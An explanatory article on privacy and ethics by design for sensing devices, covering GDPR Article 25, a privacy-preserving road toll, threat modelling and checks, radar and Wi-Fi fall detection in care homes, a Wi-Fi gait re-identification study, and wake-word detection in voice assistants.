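# Privacy by design and ethics by design in AI systems that sense their surroundings: architecture and checks

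## How a principle becomes a requirement and a check

Privacy by design is the practice of building privacy protection into a system's structure and default settings from the start. Ethics by design applies the same approach to other values, such as fairness and human agency. Engineers turn each value into design requirements and test for it during development. Both practices matter for machines that sense their surroundings, because a speaker with a microphone, a car with a cabin camera or a pair of smart glasses collects data about whoever is near, including bystanders who neither own nor operate the device. Bystanders usually haven't agreed to this and can't change the device's settings, so their protection depends on how other people built and run it.

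Turning a principle into a working protection takes several steps. A shop that hangs a camera over its door to count customers might start from the principle of data minimisation, which means collecting, exposing and keeping no more personal data than the purpose needs. A requirement makes the principle specific, for example that no image leaves the camera. A safeguard is the technical or organisational measure that enforces the requirement, such as software that counts people on the camera itself and transmits only a number. A check is any procedure that produces evidence on whether the safeguard works. An engineer could record the camera's network traffic for a week and look for anything bigger than a number. Each step can fail on its own. The requirement may cover only part of the principle, the software may have a bug, and the engineer may look in the wrong place.

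### From a Dutch report to a European duty

Architects used the phrase "privacy by design" in the 1960s when they wrote about privacy in homes, according to Dewitte's *A Brief History of Data Protection by Design* (2023). In computing, the techniques came before the name. The cryptographer David Chaum published designs for untraceable e-mail and payments in the early 1980s. In 1995 the Dutch data protection authority and the research laboratory TNO, at the request of Ontario's privacy commissioner, issued *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies: The Path to Anonymity*, a report on ways to separate the use of a system from the identity of its user. Dewitte credits the term in its present sense to Peter Hope-Tindall, whose company claimed it as a Canadian trademark first used in December 1998. Ann Cavoukian, the Ontario commissioner who made the idea famous in 2009, writes that she developed the concept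 in the 1990s. In October 2010 the world's privacy commissioners, meeting in Jerusalem, unanimously recognised privacy by design as an essential component of privacy protection.

Cavoukian, in *Privacy by Design*, sets out seven principles:

1. Prevent privacy harms before they happen.
2. Make privacy the default, so that a person who does nothing stays protected.
3. Embed privacy in the design and architecture.
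4. Keep full functionality, and treat supposed trade-offs between privacy and other goals as mostly avoidable.
5. Secure the data through their whole life, up to and including their destruction.
6. Keep the system's workings visible and open to independent verification.
7. Put the interests of the individual first.

The seven principles of privacy by design differ a good deal in how easily anyone could test them. A tester can check the second, privacy as the default setting, by taking a new device out of its box, leaving the settings alone and monitoring what it sends. The seventh, respect for user privacy, has no comparable test until somebody decides what counts as putting the individual first.

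Part of this programme became law in Article 25 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The article requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, to adopt "appropriate technical and organisational measures" that put data-protection principles into effect, both when it chooses its means of processing and during processing. The appropriate measures depend on the state of the art, the cost, the nature and purposes of the processing, and the likelihood and severity of the risks to people. Under the article's second paragraph, the controller may by default process only the data that each specific purpose needs. This limit applies to the amount collected, the extent of processing, the storage period and the accessibility of the data. Default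 settings must not make personal data accessible to an indefinite number of people without the individual's intervention.

The *Preliminary Opinion on privacy by design* (2018), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an independent EU authority, distinguishes "data protection by design", a legal duty enforceable since 25 May 2018, from "privacy by design", a wider principle with a "visionary and ethical dimension". Article 25, which sets out the legal duty, lets a controller weigh cost, whereas Cavoukian treats most trade-offs as unnecessary. Cavoukian also wants independent verification, but Article 25 merely allows an approved certificate to count as one element of proof. The EDPB's *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default*, from the board of European data protection authorities, extend the duty to systems already in operation and call for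 regular reviews of whether the measures work.

The more awkward difference is that the duty to act falls on controllers such as our shopkeeper, who cannot rewrite the camera's software. The manufacturer can, but has no direct duty under Article 25 if it never handles the footage. German statutes of 1997 and 2001 had required designs that use little personal data without tying the duty to controllers, and Dewitte considers the later assumption that controllers design their own systems flawed from the outset. The 2022 European standard EN 17529 does address manufacturers and service providers, but such standards are voluntary.

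Unlike privacy by design, ethics by design grew out of value sensitive design, a method that Batya Friedman and colleagues developed in the United States from the 1990s. The method combines three kinds of inquiry. In conceptual work, designers identify whom a technology affects, including people who never use it, and which of their values are at stake. In empirical work, they study how those people understand and experience the technology. In technical work, they examine which features support or obstruct those values. Ethics by design turns this approach into engineering procedures, of which the best known are the European Commission's method for research projects and the IEEE 7000 standard. Testing is harder here than with privacy, because a team that wants to test for fairness must first choose a measure of it, and the same system can pass on one measure and fail on another.

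### A road toll that hides the route

Engineers who tried to build from the principles found little concrete guidance in them. The principles "remain vague", Diaz said in *Engineering Privacy by Design*, a talk at Oxford in November 2011. Lawyers have said the same of Article 25, and the American law professor Ari Waldman called its language so vague as to leave the provision meaningless. Pohle (2019), in *Privacy and Data Protection by Design*, argues that engineers are no clearer than lawyers about what they mean by the term.

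In a 2011 paper, Seda Gürses, Carmela Troncoso and Claudia Diaz made data minimisation the starting point. Their 2015 revision stated the goal more exactly as minimising privacy risk and the trust that a person has to place in others. Troncoso (2017), in *privacy-preserving systems systematic reasoning for design and evaluation*, explains that the wording changed because in many well-designed systems the total amount of data does not shrink. The data stay on the user's device, travel encrypted under a key that only the user holds, or are split across several servers that would have to collude to reassemble them. These designs instead reduce the data's exposure, which a designer can do by limiting collection, disclosure, centralisation, linking, copying and retention.

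Their standard example is a road toll that depends on the distance driven, the road and the time of day. The obvious design sends every GPS position to the toll company, which computes the bill but also learns where each customer lives and works. Troncoso first separates the components the user controls from those the user doesn't, then lists the data each task needs. Charging the customer requires only the amount, and locations are needed only to compute it, so they can stay in the car if the car computes the bill. But the company must then accept a total from a device that the driver can tamper with.

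Balasch, Rial and colleagues, in *PrETP*, worked out a solution and built a prototype. It relies on commitments, a cryptographic tool that fixes a number without revealing it. The unit in the car cuts the journey into segments and looks up the price *p* of each one. It then picks a random number *r* and computes

c = g^p · h^r (mod n)

where *g*, *h* and *n* are public. The random number hides the price, and the driver cannot feasibly find another price that fits the same *c*. For every segment the company receives this commitment and a randomised fingerprint (a hash) of the place and time. It also receives a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the company that the hidden price comes from its own price list and reveals nothing else.

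Suppose a month has three segments, priced at 2, 5 and 1 euros. The unit reports a fee of 8 and the sum *R* of its three random numbers, and signs the message. The company multiplies the three commitments together. Multiplying powers of the same base adds their exponents, so the product must equal g^8 · h^R. A driver who reported 6 would fail this test. The company can therefore verify the sum without seeing any of the terms. The proof about the price list prevents a driver from adding a single segment priced at minus 5, a false entry that random inspection would almost certainly miss among hundreds.

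The toll authority makes spot checks to catch drivers who switch the unit off or feed it false positions, which arithmetic alone cannot detect. It might, for example, use a roadside camera that reads number plates. The authority passes a sighting to the company, which sends it to the car as a challenge. The unit confirms that the authority signed the challenge, so that the company cannot invent sightings to learn where the car has been. It then finds the matching segment and reveals the place, time, price and random number for that segment alone, so an honest driver gives away only a position that the authority had already recorded. The company recomputes the fingerprint, the commitment and the price. If the driver switched the unit off or faked the route, no segment will match.

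Balasch and colleagues judged the computing load light enough for low-cost commercial devices. They assume that the toll authority does not fabricate sightings and that nobody with physical access to the car hides a tracker in it. The scheme can detect cheating only where there are cameras, so an authority that wants to catch more cheats needs more cameras, and every camera records number plates outside the protection of the protocol.

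### Policy, architecture and the limits of code

The toll is an example of what Sarah Spiekermann and Lorrie Cranor in 2009 called privacy by architecture, in which the structure of the system keeps the company from getting the data. Under privacy by policy, the company gets the data and promises to handle it properly, usually through a notice, a choice for the user and internal rules. A policy costs little money and can cover nearly any situation, but it works only as long as everyone with access follows it, and a new owner or business plan can change it quickly. Changing an architecture takes engineering work, and outsiders have some chance of noticing. On many devices, though, a remote software update can replace privacy by architecture with privacy by policy, so anyone who claims privacy by architecture needs to say who can issue updates.

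Bert-Jaap Koops and Ronald Leenes, two Dutch law scholars, argued in 2014 that the whole of data protection law cannot be put into software. Legal rules depend on terms such as "necessary" and "legitimate", whose meaning varies with context and the balancing of interests, and a program cannot reliably evaluate them. They concluded that by-design duties should aim at the mindset of the people who develop and run systems, and should not be read as an order to make unlawful processing technically impossible. Porcedda (2018), in *'Privacy by Design' in EU Law*, lists Koops and Leenes among several legal scholars who stress the limits of such duties.

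In *Privacy Engineering From Principles to Practice*, Pallas, Koerner and colleagues (2024) point out that the GDPR requires measures that reduce risk in proportion to the danger and the cost, not total technical enforcement. They would often prefer a simple access-control layer that a dishonest in-house developer could bypass to a mathematically watertight one that slows the system so much that nobody installs it. They add that the law can become stricter without amendment because Article 25 refers to the state of the art. Once researchers publish a protective tool that is cheap and easy to reuse, controllers find it harder to justify doing without it.

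This is a fair answer to Koops and Leenes, because software cannot decide whether processing is lawful but can enforce a rule such as "no image leaves the camera". It is harder to reconcile with the toll example. Gürses, Troncoso and Diaz want people to have to trust the operator as little as possible, while Pallas and colleagues accept trusting the operator's staff in exchange for wider use. Which of them is right depends on whether the likely culprit is an outsider or the operator.

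Jaap-Henk Hoepman, a computer scientist at Radboud University who co-wrote the 2024 roadmap, developed eight strategies that give designers a vocabulary for both approaches. Four concern the data and four the organisation. The shop camera can illustrate all eight.

| Strategy | What it asks for | At the shop door |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise | Process as little personal data as possible | Film the doorway only, at low resolution |
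| Hide | Keep data from people who do not need them | Encrypt whatever the camera stores or sends |
| Separate | Process data in different places | Keep visitor counts apart from payment records |
| Abstract | Reduce detail | Report hourly totals |
| Inform | Tell people what happens | Put up a sign before the entrance |
| Control | Give people a say | Offer a way to object, or a door without a camera |
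| Enforce | Set a policy and uphold it | Restrict who may change the camera's settings |
| Demonstrate | Show that the policy holds | Log every access and let someone inspect the log |

### One camera, one data flow

Following sensor data through a system helps a designer see what could go wrong. The data can pass through six places. The sensor turns light, sound or radio waves into a signal, which the device processes and may store. The network carries some of the result through a home router and an internet provider's lines to a server, which keeps it and usually makes backups. A human reviewer may then see or hear a sample, for instance to find out why the software made a mistake. The sample and the reviewer's labels may enter a training set, the collection of examples from which developers build the next version of the model. That model then returns to the device as an update. On-device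 processing, the analysis of sensor data on the device that captured it, is meant to keep the data from leaving the device. Each step beyond the device adds people who could misuse the data and copies that somebody would have to delete.

Threat modelling is the systematic search for what could go wrong at each point. LINDDUN, which researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium developed for privacy, begins with a diagram of the people, processes, stores and flows in a system. The analyst goes through the diagram with seven categories of threat, whose initials make up the name, then ranks the threats and picks a remedy for the serious ones. Suppose the shop camera sends video clips to a server. On that single flow the analyst would look for:

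- **Linking.** Someone matches clips from different days by gait or coat and builds up a history of visits.
- **Identifying.** Someone compares the time of a clip with a card payment and puts a name to a face.
- **Non-repudiation.** A customer can no longer credibly deny having been there, which matters if the shop is a pharmacy.
- **Detecting.** An eavesdropper who cannot decrypt the clips still sees a burst of traffic whenever somebody walks in.
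- **Data disclosure.** The clips contain far more than a count requires, and more people can open them than need to.
- **Unawareness and unintervenability.** Customers do not know about the flow and have no means of stopping it.
- **Non-compliance.** The server keeps clips for longer than the law or the shop's own notice allows.

If the camera counts visitors on the device and sends only the total, nobody can link or identify visitors from a number such as 40. The eavesdropper may still learn when each person enters if the camera reports every arrival immediately, but a fixed hourly report removes that threat. Customers remain as unaware of the sensing as before. An architectural remedy can therefore address most of the threats on the list while leaving bystanders no better off on the last few.

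### Five kinds of check

Document review means reading an organisation's specifications, privacy notices, contracts and, above all, impact assessment for its system. An impact assessment, written before the system is used, analyses the harm the system could do to people and the measures against it. The GDPR requires one where processing is likely to pose a high risk. A reviewer can establish what the organisation considered, which dangers it overlooked and whether its documents contradict each other, but not whether the device behaves as they describe. Borovits, Tamburri and Van Den Heuvel (2026), in *Privacy Engineering*, report that large-scale analyses of small apps that run inside bigger ones found widespread mismatches between the code and the stated policy. The assessment may also come too late. Cronk, in a white paper on privacy by design, observes that most assessments begin after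 the engineers have proposed a design, when the more private architectures may already have been ruled out.

In a bench test, engineers feed a system known inputs under controlled conditions and measure the output. For the shop camera, they might send 1,000 people and 200 prams through a mock doorway and record how many people it misses and how often it reports a person where there is none (a false positive). Raising the threshold, the score above which the software reports a detection, reduces false positives but increases misses. A good bench test gives exact and repeatable figures, but only for the version, lighting and people tested.

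In an attack test, testers act as opponents instead of supplying neutral input. They try to extract data, fool the sensor or re-identify people, which means working out who someone is from data meant not to reveal it. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one proves only that these testers did not find one with the time and tools they had. Troncoso therefore recommends reporting the probability that a given action belongs to a given person, based on everything an attacker can observe. Troncoso cites an analysis of 1.5 million people over 15 months in which four points in time and space were enough to single out 95% of them, even though times were recorded only by the hour and locations were no more precise than the area a phone mast covers.

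In an audit, an examiner, preferably an independent one, compares an organisation's records, settings and staff practice with a set of criteria. This is often the only way for an outsider to learn about the server, the human reviewers and the training set, which cannot be examined by testing the device. An audit depends on the access the organisation grants and the records the system keeps. Dewitte recounts a case before the European Court of Human Rights that shows how a system's design can prevent an effective audit. A woman who received HIV treatment at the Finnish hospital where she worked complained that colleagues had looked at her file. The patient register logged only the five most recent consultations, so she could not prove it, and the Finnish courts dismissed her claim. In 2008 the European Court held that Finland had failed to protect her private life.

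Field observation studies a product in ordinary use, outside the laboratory and often without the maker's help. It can catch faults that no document or bench test would reveal. In one example from Borovits and colleagues, scans of services that encrypt internet address look-ups found invalid security certificates on about 60% of the servers for one protocol and 44% for another. However, an observer who records network traffic can see when a device sends data but often cannot read the data, and cannot see what happens to it after it arrives. Rare events may not occur during the observation. The observer's behaviour also affects the results. Websites track visitors more heavily once they accept a consent banner, so a measuring program that never clicks "accept" will underestimate the tracking.

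### What researchers have studied and neglected

For the same review, Borovits and colleagues searched four research databases for work published between May 2018 and March 2025. They kept 90 studies, sorted the contents into thirteen themes and gave each study one main theme. Privacy-enhancing technologies, such as encryption schemes and methods that add statistical noise to data, were the most common main theme, followed by governance and accountability. Three themes were not the main theme of any study: data minimisation and purpose limitation, incident response, and the management of data over their lifetime, including retention and deletion.

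Although minimisation was never the main subject, eleven of the 90 studies discussed it, in passing or at some length, through local processing or training methods that leave raw data where they are. The selection also favours academic work, since a company's internal testing rarely reaches a journal. Even so, the kinds of check are unevenly represented. About forty studies contain benchmarks or measurements of deployed systems, and four contain evaluations with human participants. Researchers usually report how much a privacy technique reduces accuracy, but are less consistent about reporting whether it withstands an attack. Few followed an accountability scheme over time, and they rarely measured whether a large system handles requests for access or deletion quickly and reliably. For sensor data, the evidence is therefore thinnest on finding and deleting every copy of a recording once it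 is on a server.

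## Care rooms monitored by radar or Wi-Fi instead of cameras

Many falls happen in bathrooms and bedrooms, where few people would accept a camera. Makers of radar and Wi-Fi sensors promise the same fall alarms without images. Choosing such a sensor is a form of data minimisation that takes effect before any software runs, because a device without a lens cannot photograph a resident, whoever controls it. Vayyar (2026), a radar manufacturer, reports more than 316 of its sensors in care homes, sheltered housing and private homes across the English county of Essex. One 69-bed home in Colchester has 138 of them. *Improving the Accuracy of mmWave Radar for Ethical Patient Monitoring*, a study on mental health care, gives the usual argument for the technology, which is that radar can locate a patient without a wearable tag or identifiable data.

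### What each sensor records

Millimetre-wave radar for care rooms usually transmits at 60 to 64 GHz, a wavelength of about 5 millimetres, according to the review *Research of Fall Detection and Fall Prevention Technologies*. The waves bounce off a body, and the delay before they return gives its distance. Differences between the echoes at several antennas give its direction, and the change from one echo to the next gives its speed. Software turns the echoes into a point cloud, a sparse set of dots in space.

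In a fall, the dots sink quickly and stay near the floor. Texas Instruments' *Fall Detection Using mmWave* describes a simple starting rule for developers that compares a person's current height with their height 2.5 seconds earlier. At the most sensitive setting, a person 2 metres tall counts as fallen once their measured height drops to 1.6 metres. A tall person who sits down briskly could trigger a false alarm at that setting, while a less sensitive one may miss somebody who slides slowly out of a chair. Other systems, such as the one in *Reliable Quasi-Static Post-Fall Floor-Occupancy Detection Using Low-Cost Millimetre-Wave Radar* (2026), are designed to detect a person already lying on the floor.

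Radar can detect breathing because its waves are short. If the chest rises by 1 millimetre, the round trip shrinks by 2 millimetres, which is two fifths of a 5-millimetre wavelength and shifts the returning wave by 144 degrees of its cycle. Most Wi-Fi devices use waves two or five inches long, according to MIT Technology Review's *How Wi-Fi sensing became usable tech* (2024). The same breath shifts these longer waves by about 14 or 6 degrees, which is much easier to lose in noise.

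Wi-Fi sensing uses the signals that already carry data through a room. Each transmission opens with a pattern the receiver already knows. The receiver compares this pattern with what arrived, on many slightly different frequencies, to calculate how much walls, furniture and bodies have weakened and delayed the signal at each frequency. These measurements are called channel state information (CSI). A moving person changes them, and software can learn which changes go with walking, falling or breathing. The engineer Neal Patwari demonstrated breathing detection more than a decade ago, lying in a hospital bed among 20 transceivers. Even so, in February 2024 MIT Technology Review knew of no commercially viable Wi-Fi device for detecting breathing or falls. Companies were mostly selling presence and movement detection.

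A depth sensor measures the distance to every point in its view, often by timing infrared light. Of the sensors discussed here, it comes closest to taking a picture, since it records the shape of the room and the people in it, but not their colour. It can detect falls and, at close range, the chest movements of breathing. A low-resolution thermal sensor records a grid of temperatures, in some models only eight cells by eight. A standing person appears as a warm patch, which spreads out after a fall. The grid is too coarse to show breathing. Detecting breathing from heat requires a thermal camera with enough resolution to pick out the warm air at the nostrils.

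### Staged falls and real ones

Radar detects falls well in published tests. *Real-Time Fall Detection in Indoor Environments Using FMCW Radar* summarises work by Hsu and colleagues, who reached about 96% accuracy with a 60 GHz radar on more than 700 recordings from three bathrooms and two other indoor spaces. Such results call for some caution, because researchers cannot safely ask frail people to fall. Many radar detectors have therefore been trained on scripted falls by young volunteers or mannequins, as *Radar-Based Fall Detection for Assisted Living* (2026) points out, and these include too few slow collapses, faints and violent slips. *Exploring the Feasibility of Fall Detection Using Bluetooth Low Energy Channel Sounding* describes the same weakness in fall detection generally.

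Falls are also far more common in a collection of recordings than in ordinary life. Suppose a resident sits, bends or lies down 50 times a day and the detector misreads 4% of these movements. Staff would get two false alarms a day from a person who may fall only a few times a year. Accuracy alone does not show how often false alarms occur. *Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology* discusses two more useful measures, false alarms per hour or day and precision (the share of alarms that are real falls).

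*Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection* is a recent study that reports on 267 observation days in a care setting for people with parkinsonian syndromes (Parkinson's disease and related disorders). None of the falls were staged. The system used a camera, so the results do not carry over to radar, but they give an idea of how hard real falls are to detect. The software detected 39 of the 74 falls in the camera's view, or 53%, while staff reported 21. Only 45% of the software's alarms were for real falls, which works out at roughly 47 false alarms, or one every five or six days.

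The developers updated the software partway through the study. It detected 16 of 40 falls before the update and 23 of 34 afterwards, but false alarms rose from about one every eight days to one every four or five. If each observation day covers one resident, a 69-bed home would get about twelve false alarms a day at the study's overall rate. The overall detection rate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 41% to 64%, and several falls came from the same people.

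Vayyar says that its Essex installation has cut fall-related hospital admissions and "long lies" (long periods on the floor after a fall) to zero. Published evidence is less encouraging. The systematic review *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults*, which covers various kinds of fall detector, found that the evidence does not confirm a reduction in falls or in injuries from them. An alarm that sounds after a fall can't prevent it, so time spent on the floor may be a fairer measure of what residents get in return for being monitored.

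### Recognising people by their walk

The best evidence against the claim that these sensors are anonymous comes from *BFId* (Todt, Morsbach and Strufe, 2025), a study from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany. *BFId* tests an attack that exploits beamforming, a feature of ordinary Wi-Fi in which a router steers its signal towards each device. To aim correctly, the router regularly requests measurements of how its signal is reaching the devices on its network. Each device replies with a compressed summary of its channel measurements, called beamforming feedback information, which it sends unencrypted. Anyone within range can collect the replies of all the devices with a common Wi-Fi card, without needing a password or transmitting anything.

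The attacker in this study has labelled recordings of a person from earlier occasions and wants to recognise that person again. The label could be the hardware address of the person's phone. Once the attacker has linked that address to the way the person walks, leaving the phone at home no longer prevents recognition.

The researchers recruited 197 people from a student panel, with an average age of 23. Each participant walked through the test area 20 times in both directions at a normal pace, and then with a backpack, with a crate of bottles, through a turnstile and at a faster pace. Antennas recorded them from four positions, one of them in a neighbouring room. Technical faults left usable feedback signals for only 161 people. The researchers trained a fairly simple neural network on 80% of the normal walks and tested whether it could identify the walker in the remaining 20%. It was right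 99.5% of the time, with about six errors in some 1,260 walks, compared with 0.6% for guessing.

To check whether the network had learned something about the room during each visit rather than about the person, Todt and colleagues tested it on recordings of the empty room made just before each participant came in. The network's top two guesses included the participant before or after the recording in only 2.3% of cases, close to chance. They also removed some of the feedback reports to test whether a router could protect people by requesting fewer, and accuracy hardly fell.

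The attack failed when the researchers changed the antenna position. A network trained on one position and tested on the others was right less than 5% of the time. Even between two antennas at the same spot but at different heights, the best accuracy was a little over 25%. An attacker therefore needs a reporting device that stays where it was during training, such as a smart plug or a television rather than a phone.

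Earlier experiments used channel state information, which requires modified software on particular Wi-Fi cards. The Karlsruhe paper lists two dozen such experiments, and only one was an attempt to tell more than 50 people apart. FreeSense, WifiU and CrossSense show the range of group sizes tested.

| Experiment | People | Correct | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeSense | 6 | 88.9% | 16.7% |
| WifiU | 50 | 79.3% | 2% |
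| CrossSense | 100 | 80% | 1% |
| Karlsruhe, channel state information | 170 | 82.4% | 0.6% |
| Karlsruhe, beamforming feedback | 161 | 99.5% | 0.6% |

Small experiments can make a method look more accurate than it is. When the Karlsruhe team rebuilt FreeSense and tried it on random groups of six from their own recordings, it averaged 69%, compared with the published 89%, and it did much worse on larger groups. The same caution applies to radar. *A Review on Radar-Based Human Detection Techniques* describes an experiment by Sasakawa and colleagues in which a radar array recognised people by their breathing. The claimed success rate was up to 100%, but the experiment had only eight registered and four unregistered subjects.

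Many of the researchers who built Wi-Fi identification systems called them "privacy-preserving", as Todt and colleagues point out, apparently because no camera was involved.

### What the Wi-Fi sensing standard protects

In September 2025, IEEE, which develops the Wi-Fi standards, published 802.11bf, an amendment for sensing (IEEE, 2025). It gives devices a common way to take measurements that could help estimate the "range, velocity, and motion of objects". One device requests a measurement session with another, which can accept, propose different settings or decline. Through sensing by proxy, a phone or other device can request that the router take the measurements for it.

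The amendment defines protected versions of the sensing messages. A router can also require a device outside its network to agree on an encryption key before any session starts, and must then discard requests from devices that have not done so. This keeps outsiders from reading or requesting certain measurements. However, only devices take part in the negotiation, so the protocol lets a television decline to participate but gives the person in front of it no way to do so. In a general notice, IEEE asks users of its standards to evaluate data privacy themselves under the applicable law.

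Oscar Au, a member of the group that wrote the amendment and a vice president of the sensing company Origin Wireless, told MIT Technology Review that he and other members had raised privacy and security concerns. The committee decided that the concerns needed an answer but were outside its mandate. Todt and colleagues wrote that the planned amendment had no privacy protections at all. That claim is too strong for the messages, which have some protection, but it fairly describes the position of the people in the room.

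Encrypting the older beamforming reports would stop anyone without the network's credentials from carrying out the Karlsruhe attack, but it would require a change to the Wi-Fi standard and might leave existing devices incompatible. Adding noise to the signal can slow the network. *Protecting Human Activity Signatures in Compressed IEEE 802.11 CSI Feedback* (2025) reports that most existing countermeasures lack a formal guarantee and proposes a feedback method with a provable one. IEEE published a separate amendment on data privacy, 802.11bi, in October 2026. Repeating the Karlsruhe attack on equipment that follows the amendment would show whether it helps against this attack. None of these measures restricts a company that runs the sensors and receives the measurements legitimately.

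### Two bits in a household of four

Information theory offers a way to calculate how much a sensor must reveal before it singles somebody out. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that splits the candidates in half. To single out one of *N* equally likely people takes

log₂ *N* bits.

Singling out one person takes about 7.6 bits among the 197 people recruited in Karlsruhe, and about 7.3 among the 161 with usable recordings. For the 69 beds in Colchester, it takes 6.1 bits. For a household of four, it takes only 2, because two yes-or-no questions separate four people.

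Suppose a weak radar can only sort walkers into four equally common speed bands, which gives 2 bits of information. Among 197 strangers, about 49 would share the right band, so the radar could not identify anyone. But in a household where the grandmother uses a walking frame, one parent has a limp, the other walks normally and the teenager runs, the same radar could identify whoever was in the corridor every time. If two of them walked at the same speed, distinguishing them would take one more bit of information, such as which bedroom the walker came out of.

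For somebody who lives alone, the figure is log₂ 1, which is zero. Emily Nikolich, aged 96, had five Wi-Fi sensing disks in her New Jersey condo, installed with her permission. The app showed movement near each disk without identifying anyone, but her son could still follow her from bed to bathroom and back because she lived alone. Taj Manku, who runs the Wi-Fi sensing company Cognitive Systems, told Wi-Fi NOW that analysing its anonymised data "would yield no information about individual people", but this cannot be right when the customer's account belongs to a person living alone.

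Better fall detection may reduce privacy. A grandmother's fall looks much like a child jumping off a couch to these sensors, so researchers are working on ways to recognise the members of a household and reduce false alarms. A system that does this would also keep a record of each person by name.

### The picture nobody took

Defenders of these sensors can accept all of this and still reply that an intimate image cannot leak if none was taken. A hacker, a careless employee or a new owner of the company would find dots and numbers instead of footage of somebody undressing. Manku makes this comparison, noting that a camera shows a person's face and what the person is doing. The protection is also unusually durable, because a remote software update cannot add a lens to a radar.

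For a bathroom, this seems to me a decisive argument against the camera.

The lack of images is a weak argument for calling a radar sensor private. An update can extract more from the same echoes, and some systems already measure much more than falls. *Reimagining falls prevention with insights from systems mapping* describes a home radar that captures no images or video but does collect health information. It measures gait speed and activity levels, which its developers use to distinguish people who fall from people who don't. Radar also works through a blanket, which would block a camera's view.

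Monitoring with radar or Wi-Fi does not always avoid images either. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have generated body outlines from Wi-Fi signals, though not accurately, and a depth sensor records the shape of the body by design. The company Inspiren combines radar with cameras above hospital and care-home beds. Buyers therefore have to ask which sensors a product contains, especially since the camera system in the Parkinson's study is also described as "privacy-preserving".

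Visitors and care workers may be able to spot a camera, but they cannot tell whether a light bulb is sensing them. Palak Shah of the National Domestic Workers Alliance thinks the sensors' records could help carers prove that they were at work and are owed wages, but expects employers to use the records against workers more often. Daniel Kahn Gillmor, a technologist at the American Civil Liberties Union, rejects the argument that cameras already reveal more, calling it "privacy nihilism".

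### What a fair test needs

A test of whether such a sensor keeps people anonymous has to specify the attacker. In Karlsruhe, recognition failed when the antenna position changed, so an accuracy figure means little unless the test also states the attacker's equipment, position and earlier recordings. A sensor may protect against a neighbour with a Wi-Fi card but not against an employee of the manufacturer who has stored point clouds and a list of rooms, or the reverse.

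Testers must also report how many people took part and who they were. Students in their twenties, whom the researchers had asked not to wear baggy clothes, skirts or heels, poorly represent residents with walking frames. Frail people might be easier to tell apart, or harder if their walk changes more from day to day. The test should also include care workers, visitors and people the system has never recorded. The Karlsruhe network always had to choose one of 161 people, so the experiment could not measure how often it would mistake a stranger for one of them.

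Finally, the testers have to repeat the test on later days. Each Karlsruhe participant made one visit of up to an hour, so the training and test walks probably shared the same shoes, clothes and room arrangement. The empty-room check rules out the room alone as the explanation for the recognition, but not the shoes or clothes. Todt and colleagues leave the question of long-term robustness open. If recognition dropped sharply after three weeks, a resident would have much less to fear from the neighbour with the Wi-Fi card, but the employee with the list of rooms would still know who sleeps in each single room.

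## Voice assistants that wait for a wake word

A voice assistant needs a microphone, so any privacy protection has to come from software. The makers of smart speakers and phones promise that a device will send audio to their servers only after somebody says a wake word, such as "Alexa", "Hey Siri" or "OK Google". A program on the device analyses every sound in the room and should allow audio to be sent only when it detects the wake word. If it mistakes another sound for the wake word, the company may receive a piece of private conversation.

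### From the microphone to the server

Apple explained in 2017 that the microphone in an iPhone takes 16,000 sound samples a second. The phone keeps the latest samples in a ring buffer, a small memory in which new sound constantly overwrites the oldest. Without a buffer, the phone would lose the beginning of the wake word before it recognised the end.

According to a later Apple article, from the time of iOS 17, a low-power processor that is always on then runs a small neural network on each short slice of sound. The network estimates probabilities for 23 possibilities: silence, background noise, and three stages of each of the seven speech sounds in "Hey Siri" and "Siri". Another program combines the estimates from successive slices into a score for the whole phrase. The phone discards the audio if the score is low; otherwise, the main processor runs a larger network on the same audio. The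 small network should catch nearly every real wake word, even if it raises some false alarms, and the larger one should reject similar phrases such as "seriously" or "cereal".

An iPhone then compares the voice with phrases that its owner recorded during set-up. Finally, other programs examine everything the person said to judge whether it was meant for the assistant, as "Siri, what time is it?" would be and "Let's go grab lunch" would not. On recent hardware, all these steps run on the device. Comparing voices is less useful on a smart speaker, because visitors should be able to use it too.

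For *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) took control of a first-generation Amazon Echo and decrypted its traffic. A small wake-word detector ran on the speaker and a larger one on Amazon's servers. When the small detector reported a wake word, the Echo switched on its light and began uploading audio, starting from about half a second before the word. If the server found no wake word, it sent a command to stop, but by then one or two seconds of audio had left the home. Apple, Google and Microsoft also used server checks at the time. These checks limit how much audio a company receives by mistake, but they can begin only after some audio has been uploaded.

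Amazon also tried to prevent unwanted recordings triggered by its own advertisements, which might set off thousands of speakers at once. Each Echo stored about 50 acoustic fingerprints, mostly of current commercials, and was supposed to ignore a wake word in audio that matched one. But the speaker also reported the matches to Amazon, which gave the company new personal data. Schönherr and colleagues warned that Amazon could use these reports to build a profile of what a household watches.

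### Where to set the threshold

The Echo's detector gave each sound a score between 0 and 1, and the Echo sent audio to Amazon when the score was above 0.57. While the speaker was playing music or handling a call, the threshold fell to 0.43, presumably because noise makes a real wake word harder to recognise. The Echo would therefore send a phrase that scored 0.5 to Amazon while playing music, but not while idle. MacRumors' *Apple Says 'Hey Siri' Detection Briefly Becomes Extra Sensitive* (2017) describes a similar adjustment on the iPhone, which temporarily became easier to activate after a failed first attempt.

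A higher threshold makes the assistant miss more commands. Suppose a household gives 20 commands a day, and a stricter setting raises the share missed from 2% to 5%. Someone then has to repeat a command about once a day instead of about three times a week. Customers notice missed commands at once, whereas many false activations happen when nobody is looking at the speaker. A manufacturer that relies on complaints will therefore tend to set the threshold too low. Since April 2020, Google has let users adjust the sensitivity.

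The number of unintended clips a household sends in a year is roughly

*a* × *h* × *s* × 365

where *a* is the number of false activations per hour of speech at the first detector, *h* is the hours of speech a day near the device (including television), and *s* is the share that the second detector lets through. The following values are illustrative:

| Quantity | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| False activations per hour of speech (*a*) | 0.2 |
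| Hours of speech a day (*h*) | 5 |
| Share the second detector lets through (*s*) | 0.5 |
| Unintended clips a year | about 183 |

The first detector in this household makes one mistake a day, and the second corrects half of these mistakes. If both detectors run on the device, about 183 clips leave the home in a year. If the second runs on a server, the device sends at least a second or two of audio for each of the 365 mistakes, and more for about 183 of them.

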